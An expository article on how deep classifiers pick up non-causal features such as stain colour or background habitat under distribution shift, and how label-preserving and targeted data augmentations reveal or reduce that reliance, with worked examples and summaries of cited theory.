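# Non-causal features in deep classifiers under distribution shift, and how augmentations expose them

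## Causal features, non-causal features and changing data

A deep classifier is a many-layered neural network that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as images or text, into classes. Its accuracy can drop sharply when inputs come from a new source. In one well-studied case, from *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for measuring such drops, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to detect breast cancer tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue. The training slides came from three Dutch hospitals and the test slides from another, which the researchers chose because its patches looked the most distinctive. Laboratories stain tissue to make cells visible under a microscope, and each does it slightly differently. The classifier was right on about 93 per cent of held-back patches from the training slides and about 70 per cent of patches from the new hospital.

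The stain is a likely cause. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues found in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) that tumour and normal patches in the training slides differ enough in average colour for a simple colour threshold to partly separate them. Such a rule helps during training but can fail when the stain changes.

A feature is any property of the input that a classifier could use, such as the shape of the cells or the shade of the stain in a tissue slide. A feature is causal if the correct label depends on it in a way that stays the same when the source of the data changes. Cell shape is causal in this sense. A non-causal feature has no direct causal relation to the label, even if the two are closely correlated in some data. The shade of the stain is non-causal, since restaining a slide doesn't change whether the patient has cancer. A correlation between a feature and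 the label in the training data is spurious if it weakens, disappears or reverses in other data.

A non-causal feature does harm only if the network both encodes it and uses it to classify. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a feature extractor turns the input into a vector of numbers *z*, the representation. A linear head holds one vector *q* for each class and scores the class by the dot product *z* · *q*, a weighted sum of the numbers in *z*. The network predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, tumour and normal, the prediction depends only on the sign of *z* · (*q*<sub>tumour</sub> − *q*<sub>normal</sub>). If a darker stain shifts *z* by a vector *v*, this value changes by *v* · (*q*<sub>tumour</sub> − *q*<sub>normal</sub>). When that change is zero, the stain doesn't affect the prediction,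 even though the network encodes it. When it is large, a new stain can change the prediction even though the cells are the same.

### Domains, shifts and four datasets

A domain is one source of data, such as a hospital, a camera or a microphone. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data people use it on. Koh and colleagues give each domain *d* its own distribution *P<sub>d</sub>* over inputs and labels. They treat the training data as a mixture Σ *q<sub>d</sub>P<sub>d</sub>*, where the weight *q<sub>d</sub>* is the domain's share, and the test data as a mixture with different weights.

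Two situations fit that description. In a subpopulation shift, every group in the test data also occurs in the training data, but in a different proportion. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) gives the example of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to say whether the person has blond hair. It contains very few blond men, so models typically learn to use "man" as a sign of "not blond", although each blond man is evidence against that shortcut that a model could learn from. In a shift to new domains, the test data comes from sources that are absent from the training data, as with the new hospital. Slides from the three training hospitals need not contain any evidence of what the new hospital's stain looks like.

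Camelyon17, the tumour task, is one of four datasets that recur in this research. It has about 450,000 patches from 50 slides, ten from each of five hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data, one supplies the data for choosing settings, and one supplies the test data. Koh and colleagues balanced each split so that half its patches contain tumour.

iWildCam consists of 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras that heat or motion sets off. The classifier has to choose among 182 classes, one of which is "empty", and the test cameras are not among the 243 training cameras.

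Gao and colleagues assembled BirdCalls from public recordings. The dataset has 4,897 five-second clips from 12 microphones in the north-eastern United States, Hawaii and the south-western Amazon basin. Each clip contains one of 31 bird species or no bird. Clips from nine microphones are used for training, and clips from the other three are used to test performance on new domains.

CivilComments contains about 450,000 reader comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers judged whether each comment was toxic, and crowdworkers also marked whether it mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. A classifier may learn to treat the mere mention of Islam, for example, as a sign of toxicity. CivilComments is an example of subpopulation shift because comments of every kind appear in the training data.

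These datasets need different measures. Accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right, suits Camelyon17 because the two classes are equally common. It suits iWildCam badly because about a third of the photographs are empty, so a program that always answered "empty" would be right a third of the time without finding an animal. Researchers therefore use macro F1 for iWildCam and BirdCalls. For each class, they compute precision (of the inputs that the classifier put in the class, the share that belong there) and recall (of the inputs that belong in the class, the share that the classifier put there). The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is its unweighted average over the classes, so the ocelot class counts as much as the empty class. The program that always answered "empty" would have a macro F1 of about 0.3 per cent.

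The usual measure on CivilComments is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group. Koh and colleagues form 16 groups by pairing each of the eight identities with each of the two labels. They need to separate the labels because a model could be equally accurate on comments that mention two different identities but make opposite mistakes, flagging harmless comments about one and passing abusive comments about the other.

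### The causal graph

Researchers usually show the difference between causal and non-causal features in a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In Liu and colleagues' version, causal factors, such as the state of the cells, have arrows to both the label and the input, while non-causal factors, such as the stain, have an arrow only to the input. Factors are part of the process that produces the data, and features are the traces they leave in the input. The slide image therefore contains traces of both the cells and the stain, but the label depends only on the cells.

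Those arrows alone do not explain why stain and label are correlated. *Latent Causal Invariant Model* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adds a hidden common cause of the causal and non-causal factors. In its example, somebody collects photographs of cats and dogs and has fixed habits about when to go out. On sunny mornings the pictures mostly show dogs on grass, and on snowy evenings they mostly show cats on snow. The time and the weather influence both the animal and the scene, so grass is correlated with "dog" in this person's collection. Somebody with other habits would collect pictures with a different correlation, but the way an animal and a scene make up a picture, and the way the animal determines the label, would stay the same.

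Given this graph, the non-causal factors add no information about the label once the causal factors are known: *P*(label | causal, non-causal) = *P*(label | causal). But a classifier receives only pixels, from which it has to infer what the animal is, and when the animal is hard to make out, the grass is informative.

Liu and colleagues assume that the shift leaves both *P*(label | causal factors) and the distribution of the causal factors unchanged, and changes only the distribution of the non-causal factors. The first assumption is easy to accept, as long as people in different places label by the same standard. The second is much stronger. Together they imply that each label has the same frequency everywhere, which is plainly false of wild animals photographed by different cameras. In Camelyon17 the label frequencies do match across hospitals, but only because Koh and colleagues balanced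 them, and the tumours still differ. Gao and colleagues report that most patients at two of the training hospitals had cancer at the earlier pN1 stage, while nearly half of those at the third had reached the later pN2 stage, and the stage affects what the cells look like. Liu and colleagues themselves list patient demographics among the sources of shift in Camelyon17, and bird populations among those in BirdCalls.

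Sun and colleagues assume less. They let the hidden common cause and its effect on the causal factors vary between domains, and hold fixed only how the factors produce the input and the label. That seems more realistic for hospitals. It also means that a fall in accuracy at a new hospital does not by itself show that the classifier relied on the stain, because some of the fall may come from tumours of a kind that was rare in training.

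Some papers draw these arrows in the opposite direction. In *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020), the label causes features such as shape and texture, the domain causes features such as colour and orientation, and a hidden common cause links the domain to the label. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) also treats prediction as inferring a cause from its effects, and assumes that only the distribution of the hidden common cause can differ between domains. Both directions make sense for a tumour, because the disease changes the cells, but the label in the dataset is the judgement of a pathologist who looked at them. The choice matters little here, since the graph in Ilse et al. also has no direct arrow between the label and the features that the domain causes.

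### Useful features that cause nothing

A good classifier need not use only causal features. Gao and colleagues show why by classifying features without reference to causes. They ask whether a feature is associated with the label across the whole population of domains, including those absent from training, and whether it varies between domains. The answers give four kinds of feature.

| | Goes with the label across all domains | Independent of the label across all domains |
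|---|---|---|
| **Same distribution in every domain** | Object features: the animal in the photograph | Noise: which way the animal happens to face |
| **Varies between domains** | Robust domain-dependent features: habitat, tumour features that go with cancer stage | Spurious domain-dependent features: stain colour, microphone gain, whether two trees or three stand in the background |

The phrase "across all domains" is important. In general, the number of trees behind an animal does not help predict its species. But with only a few cameras, some species will happen to pass in front of particular trees, so the trees will look informative in the training data.

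Habitat is a non-causal feature, since replacing the savanna behind an elephant would not change the correct label. Yet it helps a classifier at cameras it has never had data from, because different species live in different habitats. Two of the cameras that Gao and colleagues show stand in dry Kenyan savanna and another in leafy Guatemalan forest, where there are no wild elephants. Many of the animals are blurred, half hidden or too dark for even a human annotator to make out, and in those images the background may be the best evidence of the species.

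How far a classifier can rely on habitat depends on where the new pictures come from. Gao and colleagues defend the use of habitat because camera traps photograph wild animals where they live, and Kenyan animals are not expected to turn up in Guatemala or the reverse. That argument is reasonable for camera traps but would be wrong for photos taken at a zoo. A feature is therefore robust only relative to some range of domains, and it can stop being robust when that range widens.

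The bottom left cell also contains causal features. Tumour features that correlate with cancer stage vary between hospitals because their patients differ, and these features are exactly what a pathologist looks for. A method that removed every feature that differs between hospitals would also remove some of these causal features.

Purely statistical definitions have the same problem. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls a feature "core" if its distribution given the label is the same in training and test data, and "spurious" if that distribution differs. By this test, savanna is nearly a core feature of elephants, because they appear in it in both training and test pictures. The appearance of tumour cells could count as spurious, because tumours look different at a hospital with more advanced cases.

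### Label-independent augmentations

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier depends on stain would be to stain the same tissue twice. This would be an intervention, which means setting one factor in the process that generates the data to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally cause it. Such interventions are seldom practical. Ilse and colleagues give the example of having to move a real cow into a desert.

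An augmentation is an artificial change to an input in training or testing. It can stand in for the intervention if changing the finished image gives the same result as changing the features that the domain causes before the image is produced, and leaving the other features alone. Ilse and colleagues write this requirement as aug(*f*(*h<sub>d</sub>*, *h<sub>y</sub>*)) = *f*(do(*h<sub>d</sub>*), *h<sub>y</sub>*), where *f* is the process that produces the image, *h<sub>d</sub>* stands for the features that the domain causes, *h<sub>y</sub>* stands for those tied to the label, and "do" marks the intervention.

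A label-independent augmentation must leave the correct label unchanged, and the change must be chosen without regard to that label. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, write the first condition as *f*(*gx*) = *f*(*x*) for every allowed change *g*, where *f* is now the true rule from inputs to outcomes rather than a learned classifier. They draw *g* at random from its own distribution, for example by rotating photographs of cats and dogs by random angles.

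The random draw is easy to overlook. If somebody darkened tumour slides more often than normal ones, every label would still be correct, but the augmented data would contain a new correlation between darkness and tumour.

Colour jitter on BirdCalls meets both conditions fairly clearly. The classifier receives each clip as a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other and loudness shown as colour. Microphones with different gain settings produce differently coloured pictures of the same call. Randomly changing the colours imitates this variation without changing the call's shape.

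Stain jitter on Camelyon17 takes a few more steps, which Gao and colleagues describe. Pathologists commonly use two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. The procedure takes the negative logarithm of the pixel values, which converts brightness into the amount of light absorbed, and multiplies by the inverse of a fixed matrix *M* to get a value *S* for each dye. (*M* also has a channel for a further stain, DAB.) It then replaces *S* with α*S* + β, where α is chosen at random between 1 − σ and 1 + σ and β between −σ and σ, and reverses the calculation to get an image. The result looks like the same tissue from a laboratory that stains more heavily or more lightly, and σ sets how much the staining can vary.

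For CivilComments, Liu and colleagues add a sentence before or after the comment, drawn at random from 80 that they generated with ChatGPT. Each sentence neutrally mentions all the identities in one category (gender, sexuality, religion or race), for instance "This is a post about Black and White communities." They reason that a non-toxic sentence cannot change whether the comment is toxic. This reasoning is less secure than in the other two examples, because an insult aimed at nobody in particular may read quite differently after a sentence that names a religion.

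Whether an augmentation preserves the label depends on both the task and the change. Altering colours is harmless for bird calls but removes useful evidence about strawberries, a limitation that Liu and colleagues concede in the general-purpose image augmentations they also use.

Some valuable augmentations deliberately violate the condition on the draw. For iWildCam, Gao and colleagues cut out the animal and paste it onto an empty background from a camera that has also photographed that species. The label stays correct, but the choice of background depends on it. They restrict the background this way to keep the habitat roughly right while varying the trees. This is a targeted augmentation, designed to vary only the spurious features that differ between domains and to keep the useful ones. Targeted augmentations can also be independent of the label, as stain jitter is.

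Ilse and colleagues warn that in real applications we usually cannot confirm that an augmentation changes every feature the domain causes, or that it leaves the features tied to the label unchanged. Stain jitter, for example, does not change differences in image sharpness caused by the hospital's scanner.

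## Theory: why non-causal features gain weight and what augmentations can reveal

### A worked example with two features

Suppose a classifier has to predict a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, from two numbers. The causal feature *c* equals *y* plus noise of variance 1. The non-causal feature *s* equals *y* plus noise of variance 0.25, because of how the training data were collected. The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed. In the tumour task, *c* could be a rough measurement of cell shape and *s* a precise measurement of stain colour.

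This is a small case of a model that *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) uses to study learning across domains. In that model, the best rule is a weighted sum of the features, and each feature's weight is twice its mean for the positive class divided by its variance. Here the weights are 2/1 = 2 for *c* and 2/0.25 = 8 for *s*, so the best rule predicts +1 whenever *c* + 4*s* is positive. The non-causal feature *s* gets more weight than the causal feature *c* because its variance is lower, and the formula doesn't depend on which feature is causal.

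When *y* is +1, the sum *c* + 4*s* has mean 5 and variance 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5, so the rule is right with probability Φ(5/√5), or 98.7 per cent, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that in a new domain a coin toss decides the sign of *s*. Half the time it agrees with the label, and the rule is as accurate as before. The other half, the sum has mean 1 − 4 = −3, and the rule is right only 9.0 per cent of the time. The average accuracy is 53.9 per cent, little better than guessing.

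| Rule | Training data | *s* unrelated to *y* | Link between *s* and *y* reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* + 4*s* | 98.7% | 53.9% | 9.0% |
| *s* alone | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| *c* alone | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

On the training data, the best rule beats *s* alone by only one percentage point, so held-out examples from the same source barely show that *c* matters. The rule that would survive the shift also looks by far the worst of the three on these examples.

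An augmentation can change this. If the trainer replaces *s* in every training example with a fresh value whose sign comes from a coin toss, *s* no longer carries information about *y*. Its best weight is then zero, so the classifier uses only *c* and is 84.1 per cent accurate everywhere.

Most real augmentations jitter a feature instead of replacing it, and weak jitter reduces the classifier's dependence on the feature without ending it. Adding noise of variance *v* to *s* during training reduces its weight from 8 to 2/(0.25 + *v*). With *v* = 0.75, the two features get equal weight, and accuracy when the link reverses rises from 9.0 to 50 per cent. With *v* = 3.75, the weight on *s* is a quarter of that on *c*, and accuracy under reversal reaches 77 per cent.

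### Noise in the causal feature, and what happens without it

In the example, the label produces both features. If the causal feature produced the label instead, a learner might ignore *s*, and *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) analyzes when it would. In the paper's model, a hidden common cause influences two features, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and only *x*<sub>1</sub> influences the outcome *y*. Ordinary least-squares regression then gives *x*<sub>2</sub> a weight of zero, provided that *x*<sub>1</sub> is measured exactly.

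Measurement error in the causal feature *x*<sub>1</sub> shifts weight onto the non-causal one. If the error has variance *e* and every other coefficient and variance in the model is 1, the regression gives a weight of 3/(3 + 2*e*) to the causal feature and *e*/(3 + 2*e*) to the non-causal one. With *e* = 0 the weights are 1 and 0. With *e* = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, with *e* = 3 they are equal, and as *e* grows without limit they approach 0 and 0.5. The non-causal feature gains weight because it helps the regression estimate the causal feature's true value, just as the grass in a blurred photograph helps a viewer guess the animal.

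Noise in *x*<sub>2</sub> has the opposite effect, shifting weight to *x*<sub>1</sub>. Starting from *e* = 1, adding noise of variance 5 to *x*<sub>2</sub> raises the weight on *x*<sub>1</sub> from 0.6 to 0.65 and lowers the weight on *x*<sub>2</sub> from 0.2 to 0.05. If *x*<sub>1</sub> is measured exactly, noise in *x*<sub>2</sub> makes no difference, because the weight on *x*<sub>2</sub> is already zero. When the label produces the features, as in the two-feature example, the non-causal feature gets some weight even without measurement error, unless the label can be predicted perfectly from the causal feature.

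A film review has no measurement error in this sense, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents the review imperfectly, with much the same effect. They call the step from their equations to real text speculative, though they did test it. They trained a support vector machine, a fairly simple classifier, to tell praise from criticism using 1,700 film reviews. It was right on 87.8 per cent of other film reviews and 79.9 per cent of Yelp reviews. When they replaced the words that human annotators had marked as carrying the sentiment with random ones, accuracy fell by about 11 points on films and 28.7 on Yelp. Replacing the unmarked words instead lowered accuracy by about 10 points on films and raised it by 1.5 on Yelp.

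This matches the prediction, though the 1.5-point gain is small. The pattern only partly held on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Noise in the unmarked words lowered accuracy on other datasets by 2.3 to 5.5 points, compared with 21.3 to 31.5 points for noise in the marked words.

Non-causal features can also gain weight when the causal evidence is strong. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point out that classifiers use backgrounds even when the object's shape determines the label. They therefore studied tasks in which the causal feature determines the label perfectly and a straight boundary separates the classes. In the simplest task, the causal feature equals the label *y*, and the non-causal feature equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. The max-margin classifier,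 which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example, ignores the non-causal feature in this task. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier if training continues indefinitely.

Training always leaves some weight on the non-causal feature. Both weights start at zero, and the first step of gradient descent changes each in proportion to the average of *y* times the feature, which is 1 for the causal feature and 2*p* − 1 for the other. With *p* = 0.95, the non-causal feature starts out with 90 per cent of the causal feature's weight, and training has to reduce that ratio using the few examples that break the pattern. Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance statistical. They also identify a geometric imbalance, which affects even the max-margin classifier once the data are more varied than four points. They added a two-valued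 "background colour" to handwritten digits and found that the more strongly it correlated with the label in training, the worse the max-margin classifier did when the colours were reversed.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) proves that, on a linear task with a perfectly predictive stable feature, the preference for large margins makes the trained model depend more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. On the same task, models that classify every example by the same margin depend only on the stable feature. Networks also tend to prefer simple features. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that a two-layer network learns a simple non-causal feature first, which then hinders its learning of a more complex causal one. A network may therefore rely on the stain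 even when the cells are sufficient for the diagnosis.

### Correlations that come from having few domains

The examples so far assume that *s* correlates with the label. This correlation can arise by chance when there are few domains, as with the trees behind the camera-trap animals. Gao and colleagues analysed this effect in a linear model, and their results also show which augmentations should help.

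In the model, each domain has some robust attributes, such as habitat, and some spurious ones, such as the arrangement of the trees. The value of each attribute comes from a normal distribution with variance τ². Each input contains a noisy version of its domain's attributes, with noise variance σ². The outcome, here a number rather than a class, depends on the object and on the robust attributes, weighted by the vector β<sub>robust</sub>, but not on the spurious ones.

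A training set with *D* domains, however, contains only *D* combinations of habitat and trees. A model can learn to recognise the place from its trees and infer the habitat from the place. Gao and colleagues call this the finite-domain effect. More photographs from the same cameras would not remove it, since they would only repeat the same combinations.

Four theorems describe the consequences for excess risk when each training domain has unlimited data. Excess risk is the amount by which the average squared error in new domains exceeds that of the best possible linear rule. It depends mainly on the variance ratio γ² = τ²/σ², which compares variation between domains with variation within a domain, and on the number of domain-dependent dimensions *p*<sub>dom</sub>, of which *p*<sub>robust</sub> are robust. The results below give excess risk in units of τ²‖β<sub>robust</sub>‖², the variance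 in the outcome that the robust attributes account for.

Theorem 1 covers ordinary training with fewer domains than domain-dependent dimensions. The expected excess risk is then at least

γ²/(1 + γ²) × (1 − *D*/*p*<sub>dom</sub>).

This is because *D* training domains vary in at most *D* directions, and the model learns nothing about any other direction. On average, a share 1 − *D*/*p*<sub>dom</sub> of the habitat information it needs lies in those other directions.

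Gao and colleagues ran simulations with a variance ratio of 10, 5 robust dimensions and 500 spurious ones. With 250 training domains, the lower bound on the error that ordinary training adds is 10/11 × (1 − 250/505), or 0.46. The best possible rule has an error of 0.09 from noise in the habitat features, so the added error is at least five times as large. The bound falls only linearly as domains are added, from 0.82 with 50 domains to 0.10 with 450.

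With targeted augmentation, the model has to learn about only the 5 robust dimensions instead of all 505. Theorem 2 puts the excess risk at no more than

γ²/(1 + γ²) × [1/*D* + 2(*p*<sub>robust</sub> + 2) log(4*Dp*<sub>robust</sub>) / (*D*(1 + γ²*r*)²)].

Here *r* is any number between 0 and 1 for which *D* exceeds 2(*p*<sub>robust</sub> + 2) log(4*Dp*<sub>robust</sub>)/(1 − *r*)². With *r* = 0.3, this condition requires 244 domains, so 250 is enough. The bound is then 0.031, about a fifteenth of the minimum for ordinary training.

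Theorem 3 combines the two bounds to give a range of *D* in which targeted augmentation is certain to have the lower expected risk. With these settings, the range is 240 to 311 domains. The advantage persisted outside this range in the simulations, so the range is narrow mainly because the bounds are loose.

Theorem 4 covers augmentations that randomise every domain-dependent feature, including habitat. The excess risk is then exactly γ²/(1 + γ²), or 0.91, regardless of the number of domains, because the classifier can't learn to use habitat even with data from more cameras. In this theoretical model, ordinary training never has a higher excess risk than this, because its error in any direction is greatest when it has learned nothing about that direction.

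Generic augmentations, such as flipping a picture, leave the bound of Theorem 1 unchanged because they randomise something already independent of both domain and label. In simulations with only 5,000 examples in total, they helped by stopping the model from memorising individual examples, but they remained well behind targeted augmentation when there were fewer than 1,000 domains. Randomising everything also beat ordinary training in these simulations when domains were very scarce.

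Camelyon17 has three training hospitals, and slides surely differ between hospitals in more than three ways, so the theorems suggest that ordinary training would learn very little about which differences matter. On the real slides, stain jitter reached 90.5 per cent accuracy at the new hospital, compared with 75.3 per cent for the best competing method. But the theoretical model is linear, draws test domains from the same population as training domains, and puts robust and spurious features in separate slots. Most importantly, it assumes that the augmentation's designer already knows which slots are which.

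### Augmentation as intervention

Gao and colleagues' augmentations change the features directly. Real augmentations change pixels, which is equivalent to changing the features only if the augmentations satisfy intervention-augmentation equivariance, the requirement from Ilse and colleagues given earlier.

The causal graph shows why setting features such as colour at random is enough to remove their correlation with the label. A hidden common cause affects both the label and the domain, and the domain affects these features. Randomizing the features cuts their link to the domain, so the correlation disappears even though the common cause is still there.

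Many standard augmentations are simple enough that one can check the equivariance requirement. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, so a random hue change rotates that angle by a random amount, and shuffling the red, green and blue channels is a random permutation of three elements. Equivariance holds for such a change *g* if applying *g* to the image is equivalent to applying *g* to the domain's features and leaving the features tied to the label unchanged. Where colour is itself evidence for the label, as with the strawberries, a hue change also alters the features tied to the label, so equivariance fails.

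An augmentation can preserve the label and still leave the harmful correlation in place. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) uses handwritten digits whose colours are correlated with their shapes. Rotating or enlarging a digit doesn't separate its colour from its shape. CutMix, which assembles a new picture from patches of others, doesn't either, because each patch keeps its original combination of shape and colour.

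They measure the remaining link between two factors with a quantity that, in their graph, equals twice the mutual information, which is how much can be learned about one factor from the other. If there are two equally common shapes and two colours, and shape and colour match 90 per cent of the time, the measure is 1.06 bits. Rotating the pictures does not change it, while giving every picture a random colour reduces it to zero. If the originals are kept and an equal number of randomly coloured copies are added, colour and shape still match 70 per cent of the time and the measure is 0.24 bits. Much of the benefit therefore depends on whether the unaltered pictures stay in the training set.

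Akbar and colleagues reach a more general result without considering what the domain causes. They assume only that the augmentation is outcome-invariant, meaning that changing an input this way doesn't change the outcome the true function assigns to it. The augmented data then have the same distribution as data would have if the process generating the inputs included the same random change. They call this a soft intervention because it modifies the mechanism that generates the inputs, whereas an ordinary intervention overrides it.

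For a linear model with normally distributed variables and unlimited data, training on the augmented data provably never gives a worse estimate of the true causal rule than ordinary training. The estimate is strictly better only if the augmentation perturbs features that the hidden common cause has made spuriously predictive.

To illustrate the condition, suppose the outcome is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *h*, where *h* is a hidden cause that also appears, with noise, in a second feature *x*<sub>2</sub>, and *x*<sub>1</sub>, *h* and the noise each have variance 1. Ordinary regression gives *x*<sub>2</sub> a weight of 0.5, although changing *x*<sub>2</sub> would not change the outcome. Adding jitter of variance 2 to *x*<sub>2</sub> halves this weight and reduces the error in estimating the causal rule from 0.5 to 0.125. Adding the same jitter to a third feature unrelated to *h* changes neither the weight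 nor the error.

Akbar and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to use outcome-invariant augmentations generously, since at worst they do no harm. This is consistent with Theorem 4, in which randomising the habitat does a lot of harm, because the two results concern accuracy under different conditions. Randomising backgrounds is outcome-invariant and brings the classifier closer to the causal rule, but that rule is not the best predictor where animals still live in their usual habitats. The guarantee covers accuracy when somebody sets the inputs independently of the hidden cause, so it is useful only if one expects something like that to happen.

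### What augmented pairs keep and discard

All these results concern the weight that features get in predicting a label. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) contains a theorem about representations learned without labels. In the training it covers, a network receives two versions of each unlabelled input and learns to represent them similarly.

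They divide the factors behind an input into content, which the augmentation never changes, and style, which it sometimes does. The network, or encoder, *g* minimises

E‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)‖² − *H*(*g*(*x*)),

where *x*′ is the augmented version of *x*. The first term is the average squared distance between the two representations. The second is the entropy of the representation, which is highest when representations spread evenly over the available range, and which rules out the trivial solution of representing every input by the same numbers. The theorem states that any smooth encoder that minimises this expression retains all of the content and none of the style, up to a reversible recoding.

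If an encoder used a style factor, its representations of the two versions would differ whenever that factor changed, which would raise the first term. If it dropped part of the content, it could spread its representations more widely by including that part, so it would not have minimised the second term. An encoder that minimises both terms therefore represents all of the content and none of the style.

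The conclusion requires demanding assumptions. The process that turns factors into inputs must be smooth and reversible. All combinations of content and style must be possible, though content and style may be correlated, and content may influence style. Each style factor must have some chance of changing, and when it changes, it must be able to take any value in some range around the old one. The representation must have as many dimensions as there are content factors. The result also assumes unlimited data and a perfect minimum, neither of which occurs in practice.

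With artificial data that met these assumptions, the representation predicted content almost perfectly (an *R*² of 0.98 or more, where 1 is perfect). *R*² for style was 0.07 when style was independent of content and 0.80 when content influenced it. In the second case, the encoder did not need to store style separately, because content alone predicts much of it. Being able to predict the stain from a representation is therefore weak evidence that the network encodes stain separately from content.

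In experiments on images, the results depended on how the training pairs were made. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered three-dimensional objects of seven classes, with known positions, rotations and colours, and tested which of these properties they could recover from the representation. They could always recover the class when they generated pairs by changing the underlying factors directly, but often could not when they augmented the rendered images instead. After training with small random crops alone, they recovered the class 14 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, and the background colour perfectly. With colour distortion alone, they could no longer recover the background colour, and they recovered the class 42 per cent of the time. With crops and colour distortion together, they recovered the class 100 per cent of the time.

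Cropping never changes what the object is, so under the theorem an encoder trained with crops should preserve the class. It preserved background colour instead, which was equally constant within each pair and apparently served as a shortcut. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the theorem's assumptions fail here, including that augmentations change several factors at once in correlated ways and that colour distortion produces colour combinations the rendered scenes never contained.

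Even where the theorem holds, "content" means whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged, whether or not it is causal. If a hospital's scanner affects sharpness and the augmentation varies only the stain, sharpness is content, and the encoder should keep it.

### What a response reveals

The same reasoning applies to a trained classifier. If its output depends only on causal features, an augmentation that preserves those features cannot change the output. If such an augmentation does change the output, the classifier must be sensitive to something non-causal. Liu and colleagues apply this inference to the network's internal representation, treating the directions in which augmentations move it as non-causal.

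In the two-feature example, redrawing *s* at random changes about 46 per cent of the predictions of *c* + 4*s* and none of the predictions of *c* alone, so the test distinguishes the two rules without any examples from a new domain.

Unchanged predictions under an augmentation support a much narrower conclusion, because the classifier may still rely on other non-causal features. Suppose the example has a third feature *t*, as closely tied to the label in training as *s* is, and the trainer randomises *s* but not *t*. The best rule becomes *c* + 4*t*. Redrawing *s* then changes no predictions, but when the link between *t* and the label reverses, accuracy still falls to 9.0 per cent, the same as without augmentation. Similarly, a classifier that passes every test with stain jitter could depend entirely on the sharpness of the scanner.

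The size of the variation matters as well as its kind. When the tester redraws *s*, 46 per cent of the predictions of the classifier *c* + 4*s* change, but when the tester only adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to *s*, about 0.5 per cent change. The flip rate, the share of inputs whose predicted class changes under an augmentation, therefore depends on both the strength of the augmentation and the sensitivity of the classifier. A low flip rate may mean only that the jitter was milder than the difference between two hospitals. The flip rate also doesn't count score changes that are too small to change the predicted class.

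The most important condition on a positive result is that the augmentation must preserve the evidence for the label as well as the label itself. Blurring a slide doesn't change the patient's diagnosis, so in one sense the correct label stays the same. But blur makes the cells harder to make out, so a classifier that relied only on the cells would change some of its answers. Akbar and colleagues' definition excludes such cases because it requires the true rule to give the same result on the altered input as on the original. In practice, somebody has to judge from the altered slides whether a pathologist could still read them equally well.

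A response to an augmentation also does not show which non-causal feature is responsible. When von Kügelgen and colleagues rotated their finished pictures, the object changed both position and orientation, so a classifier sensitive to that augmentation could be responding to either. A response also does not show whether the feature is harmful. A camera-trap classifier that responds to a new background may be using the trees or the habitat, and distinguishing the two would require varying the trees within a habitat and then varying the habitat.

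### Why the training data cannot choose the augmentation

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that an algorithm cannot use training inputs and labels alone to work out which features to vary. They give an example small enough to check by hand.

Processes with different causal features can produce the same pooled training data. Suppose the label and two features are binary, and both features match the label in 63.75% of the pooled cases, only the first in 11.25%, only the second in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. The first feature might determine the label with 75% reliability, while the second follows the label 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in another. But the same pooled frequencies would arise if the second feature determined the label with 85% reliability and the first followed the label 80% of the time in one domain and 70% in the other. It is a general theorem that for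 any such data, another process with a different set of causal features would produce the same data.

Lin and colleagues built both versions from coloured handwritten digits. Shape is the causal feature in the first version, and colour is in the second. The test data reversed the non-causal feature's correlation with the label, so that the two matched only 10 per cent of the time. Ordinary training reached 14.5 per cent accuracy on the first version and 80.1 per cent on the second, because it relied mainly on colour in both. A method that tries to infer the domains from the data reached 67.2 per cent on the first and 17.8 per cent on the second. It did well on the first because its built-in assumption happened to suit that version.

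Random recolouring relies on the same kind of assumption. In both versions it would leave a classifier to rely on shape, which is right about 75 per cent of the time in the first version but only about 10 per cent of the time in the second version's test data. Since the training data are the same in both cases, deciding whether to recolour requires knowing what the labels mean.

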